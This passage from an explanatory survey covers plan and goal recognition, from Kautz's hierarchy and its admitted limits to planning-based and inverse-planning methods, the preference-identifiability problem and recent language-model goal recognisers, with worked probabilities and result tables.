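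Goldman and colleagues offered a formal model and a small test program, which they didn't claim was efficient. Christopher Geib and Goldman later developed the idea of pending actions into a recogniser, described in a 2009 journal article. It finds the sets of plans that could explain the observations, calculates each set's probability, and adds up the probabilities of the sets that contain a given goal. Its limitation, according to Mirsky and colleagues, is that it must build every one of these explanations, which brings back the problem of Kautz's groupings. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, sped up the work with Yappr, a program that builds explanations by rewriting strings of symbols instead of manipulating trees.

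### Limits that Kautz conceded

Kautz ends the 1991 chapter with a list of problems, several of which probabilities alone wouldn't solve. One is the idea of a top-level act, which is meant to be an end in itself. People cook dinner in order to eat, and Kautz suggests that "stay alive" may turn out to be the only real top-level act. How far the observer should look for an explanation must therefore depend on context.

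Goldman and colleagues found the distinction between actions done for their own sake and actions done only as steps in a plan unrealistic in control rooms, where idle operators often glance at the instruments. If the plan library lists checking the temperature only as a step in raising it, the observer must conclude from every glance at the temperature that the operator wants to raise it. Their model therefore gives almost every action some probability of being done for its own sake.

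Kautz also assumes that someone has already described the agent's behaviour in suitable terms. The observer is told that the cook is making noodles, but a person in the kitchen sees only moving hands and has to recognise that they are rolling out dough. Kautz considered this gap between perception and plan recognition wide, and noted that few researchers had tried to bridge it.

The theory also does not explicitly represent the agent's goals or beliefs. The hierarchy contains only types of event and conditions on them, so an observer can conclude that someone is making a pasta dish but has no general way to represent what the cook wants from it or believes about it. This makes mistakes hard to understand, since explaining one often requires identifying a false belief.

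Kautz assumes that every plan is internally consistent and every act has a purpose, though he admits that real people make planning errors and change their minds. As a partial remedy, he suggests adding a top-level act called "Error" that can have any single observable action as its only step. The observer can then deduce less from one action. Someone who makes noodles may be making a pasta dish or an error, so the observer can no longer predict boiling. If the cook then makes marinara, the observer can again predict boiling under the minimum cardinality assumption, because spaghetti marinara explains both actions with one top-level act, whereas two errors would be two.

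Lesh and Etzioni had similar trouble with actions unrelated to the agent's goal, such as returning to the home directory out of habit. Their program assumes that every action contributes to the goal, so an irrelevant command can make it reject the correct goal. They proposed that a program could watch a user over a long period, learn which actions were regularly irrelevant, and ignore them.

Finally, the observer can't recognise a plan that isn't in the hierarchy. If someone invents a new way to make dinner, the observer will either mistake it for a familiar recipe or fail to explain it. Kautz argues that plan recognition is mainly about stereotyped behaviour, and that understanding a new plan is closer to learning. He considered letting the observer construct plans by linking the effects of one action to the preconditions of another, as Allen's earlier system did, but decided against it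 because the observer could construct infinitely many plans and he had no method for controlling the search.

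## How can a goal be inferred without a list of known plans?

Kautz decided against letting the observer construct plans because he couldn't control the search. Two decades later, planning programs had become much better at such searches, and Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used them in *Plan Recognition as Planning* to infer goals without a plan library.

The observer knows the starting situation, what each action requires, changes and costs, and which goals the agent might have. It assumes the agent wastes no effort, so it keeps a candidate goal if at least one lowest-cost plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the right order. The plan may include other actions in between, so the observer need not have seen everything the agent did.

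### Which goals fit?

One of their examples uses a tower of lettered blocks that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. "Year" doesn't use T, and "yeast" has T at the bottom, so an efficient agent with either goal would leave T on the table. The observer concludes that the word is "tray".

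An observer can check whether actions fit a goal without listing all of the goal's optimal plans, which may be huge in number. A planner finds an optimal plan for the goal, then the best plan for the goal that includes the observed actions in order. If the second plan is as good as the first, it is an optimal plan that contains the observations.

Ramírez and Geffner tested this on four kinds of problem: spelling words with blocks, walking through a network of locations, crossing a grid with locked cells and keys, and delivering packages. They took an optimal plan for a hidden goal, showed the observer some of its actions, and counted the goals that remained.

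| Problem | Candidate goals | Left after seeing 10% of actions | Left after 50% | Left after 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20.3 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Navigation | 11.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Grid with keys | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Deliveries | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

These are averages over several hundred problems of each kind. The exact method could never reject the true goal in these tests, because the observed actions always came from an optimal plan for it. It took 20 minutes or more for each block-words problem. A rough estimate made without search took less than half a second. On block words, the estimated and exact sets of goals overlapped by 74% to 94%, depending on how much the observer saw. In navigation, the two sets were identical once the observer had seen 30% of the actions.

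### When the agent takes a detour

A single wasted step can make the 2009 method reject the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) gives the example of someone who wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. The path fits no optimal plan for any of them, so the method would reject all six.

The 2010 method ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, a planner computes c(G,O), the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations O, and c(G,¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The method then uses the difference:

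Δ(G,O) = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O)

P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = exp(−β Δ(G,O))

The positive number β determines how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)). For each goal G, the observer multiplies this by the prior probability of G, then rescales the results to add up to 1, as in Bayesian recognition with a plan library.

Suppose that there are two goals, A and B, with equal priors, and β = 1. Achieving A costs 6 with the observed action and 8 without it. Achieving B costs 9 with it and 6 without. Then

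P(O | A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881

P(O | B) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

P(A | O) = 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.047) ≈ 0.95

The action saves 2 units for someone who wants A and wastes 3 for someone who wants B, so the observer is about 95% confident in A. But if B had been 20 times as likely as A beforehand, the probability of A would be only about 48%.

Comparing c(G,O) with the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind would lose information. Suppose an agent who can't move diagonally takes one step up, and the possible goals are straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. The step is on a cheapest route to all three, so the difference in cost would be zero for each. However, an agent going straight ahead would need a detour to avoid that step, whereas the other two goals have equally short routes that begin sideways. With equal priors and β = 1, the formula gives the goal straight ahead a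 probability of 47%, and each of the others 27%.

In the example of the wandering agent, A, B and C are the most likely goals for the first three steps. After six steps, C is more likely than A, because following the observed path rather than avoiding it adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching A but only about 0.8 to the cost of reaching C. By the eleventh step, the observer favours E, where the agent ends up.

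The formula considers only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more accurate. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works best when better plans are much more likely than worse ones.

The planner has to solve two problems for every goal, which takes time. With 20 candidate words and half the actions visible, an optimal planner took 24 minutes per case and always ranked the hidden goal first or joint first. A planner that kept improving its plans until a time limit did equally well in four minutes. When the same planner stopped at its first plan, it took 53 seconds but ranked the hidden goal first or joint first in only 54% of cases.

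Later research has tried to avoid this computation. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) estimate the costs from systems of linear inequalities instead of searching for plans. They also point out that the standard definition of the problem assumes the true goal is one of the candidates. An observer without a plan library therefore still needs a complete list of goals, much as Kautz's observer needs a complete hierarchy.

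### Turning a library into a planning problem

Existing plan libraries can still be useful. Ramírez and Geffner cite a 2007 result by Lekavý and Návrat showing that any acyclic library, meaning one in which no plan contains itself as a step, can be translated into the action descriptions that planners use. The reverse translation isn't always possible.

For their tests, Ramírez and Geffner converted three published libraries by hand. If a library requires one action before another, the first action gets an extra effect that the second requires. A planner can then only produce plans that follow the library's order. The libraries covered attacks on computer networks, student activities on a campus, and the preparation of breakfast, lunch and dinner.

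The kitchen problem is close to Kautz's cookbook, but the observer sees only which objects the cook takes and which appliances they use. With a tenth of the actions sampled, the optimal planner ranked the right meal first or joint first in 88% of cases, and with half sampled, it did so in every case. Several meals sometimes tied for first, so these figures overstate how often the observer could name the meal.

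Planning also makes it easier to recognise an agent with several goals. In the network problem, the candidates include combinations of up to three attacks, and the planner finds a plan that carries out all the attacks in a combination. With a library, someone has to specify how separate plans combine, which may be difficult if one plan interferes with another. The observer doesn't have to assume that the agent has as few goals as possible, because each combination has its own prior probability.

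### Watching aliens in a maze

Psychologists developed a similar idea to explain how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people infer a goal by asking which goal would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the observed person did.

In their model, an agent in situation s with goal G chooses action a with probability

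P(a | s, G) ∝ exp(β V(a, s, G))

where V is minus the expected cost of taking the action and then continuing to the goal. If β is high, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and if β is 0, the agent acts at random. Suppose that one step leads to the goal at a total cost of 5 and another at a total cost of 6. An agent with β = 2 is about 7.4 times as likely to take the better step, but an agent with β = 0.5 is only about 1.6 times as likely.

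The observer multiplies together the probabilities of the observed steps and applies Bayes' rule:

P(G | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | G, environment) × P(G | environment)

Baker and colleagues compared this model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap was a short cut to.

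In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched aliens complete one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

The researchers tested three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the alien had one fixed goal. In the second, it could change its goal on the way, and in the third, it could have a subgoal, such as an errand to run before going home. They also tested a simple rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations with people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

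| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning matched people closely in every experiment, but in the first it was barely better than the simple rule. An alien usually moves towards its goal, so the two mostly agree. They differed when the latest steps could lead to either of two goals but the earlier path favoured one. Participants took into account the earlier path, which the simple rule ignored.

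No single version matched people's answers best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose between kinds of goal according to what they have seen. They show that in each experiment the version closest to people's answers was also the one that best explained the aliens' movements. This result fits their suggestion, but the experiments didn't test it directly. The mazes were also very simple, and participants knew in advance that the aliens had goals.

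More recent work has used tasks other than mazes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone move a block and chose which of two final arrangements the person intended. In other trials, they inferred actions. The paper's model correlated with their answers at 0.88, higher than the alternatives it was tested against.

For each goal, Baker and colleagues' method requires a value for every action in every situation. Computing these values is manageable in a small maze, but a planner that only has to find two plans per goal is more practical when there are many possible situations. Ramírez and Geffner note that Baker and colleagues' method also assumes the observer sees every action up to the present.

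### Agents who plan badly

The parameter β allows for random slips, but people also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. Someone might use their only key on the wrong door and then be unable to get what they came for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) model this kind of failure in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent makes a partial plan with limited effort, carries it out, and then plans again. The observer infers both the goal and the partial plans, and so can recognise the goal even when the agent is failing to reach it.

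In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer tries to infer a reward function, which gives a numerical value to each situation or action and so captures more than a goal. Baker and colleagues treat the term as nearly equivalent to inverse planning, but in their maze experiments they fixed the penalty for every step, and the observer only had to find the destination. Inverse reinforcement learning might also require the observer to work out how much the alien dislikes long walks, or how it weighs a long walk against a better destination.

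The main objection to inferring goals from behaviour applies most strongly to this broader task. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent wants and how the agent plans. The formula for the noisy agent shows why. If we reverse the signs of β and every value V, their product stays the same, and so does the probability of every action. A person who walks to the bakery may want to be there and plan well, or may want to avoid it and plan so badly that they consistently choose the worst action. Watching the person for longer won't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation.

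Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to reject the second description. "Choose the worst action" takes about as many words as "choose the best action", and reversing all the values adds very little length. Another simple description is that the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The true description may be more complicated than these, since real people have many specific biases.

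Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reply, that the observer must add assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. Inverse planning already does this by requiring β to be positive, which means that agents tend to choose actions that serve their goals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse problem is "ill-posed" and requires strong prior knowledge about agents. Assuming that actions tend to serve goals is reasonable for someone crossing a room, which people usually do competently, but much riskier for someone with an addiction, whose behaviour may conflict with what they want. More observations of the same behaviour won't reveal whether the assumption is wrong.

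### Language models as observers

Someone still has to write down the possible goals and describe the actions, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies as a limitation of Bayesian methods for open-ended instructions. Large language models have learned a lot about what people do and why, so researchers have tried using them as observers or as sources of the missing information.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests how well language models infer an agent's goal in four planning problems, including block words and a campus problem. Each model received a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, then assigned a probability to every goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had, or tied for, the highest probability. The paper compares the models with a method based on landmarks, which are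 actions that any plan for a goal must include. This method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

| Observer | Correct after seeing 10% of actions | Correct after 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS's early lead is partly due to the scoring. Given 10% of the actions, it put an average of 4.9 goals in joint first place, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it relied on general knowledge of what is likely instead of the observations. Qwen often returned no answer.

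The comparison may underestimate some models. The prompt asked for the probabilities before any explanation. It also didn't mention that actions might be missing, so some models treated the agent's actions as impossible. GPT-OSS generated roughly six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, which suggests it worked through the problem before answering. As a next step, the researchers propose asking for the reasoning first.

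In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to suggest possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each of them. They then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference.

In one of their experiments, someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and returns to the Chinese restaurant. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese food second. Out of 20 possible explanations, the combined method gave this one a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when prompted directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined method lowered the probability of this explanation to 0.3%.

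Gelpí and colleagues also used a benchmark of 300 scenarios in which someone searches for objects in an apartment. On questions about the person's goal, GPT-4 alone was right 34.0% of the time, the combined method 67.5%, and human participants 74.0%. The combined method did better than human participants when the person in the scenario had updated their beliefs (80.4% against 65.0%), but much worse in the "Goal-False" category (46.6% against 76.7%). GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do unaided.

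*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process by having a language model also choose which beliefs and goals to include. The model adds more when the answer remains uncertain, as long as the gain in confidence justifies the extra computation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build a structure without knowing the design. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible design, and the robot compares these predictions with the person's actions.

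A language model makes it easier to list possible goals, but the list can still omit the true one. The observer may then become very confident in a wrong goal. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the suggested goals may also reflect stereotypes, in which case the calculation can make a biased guess look like a rational conclusion.
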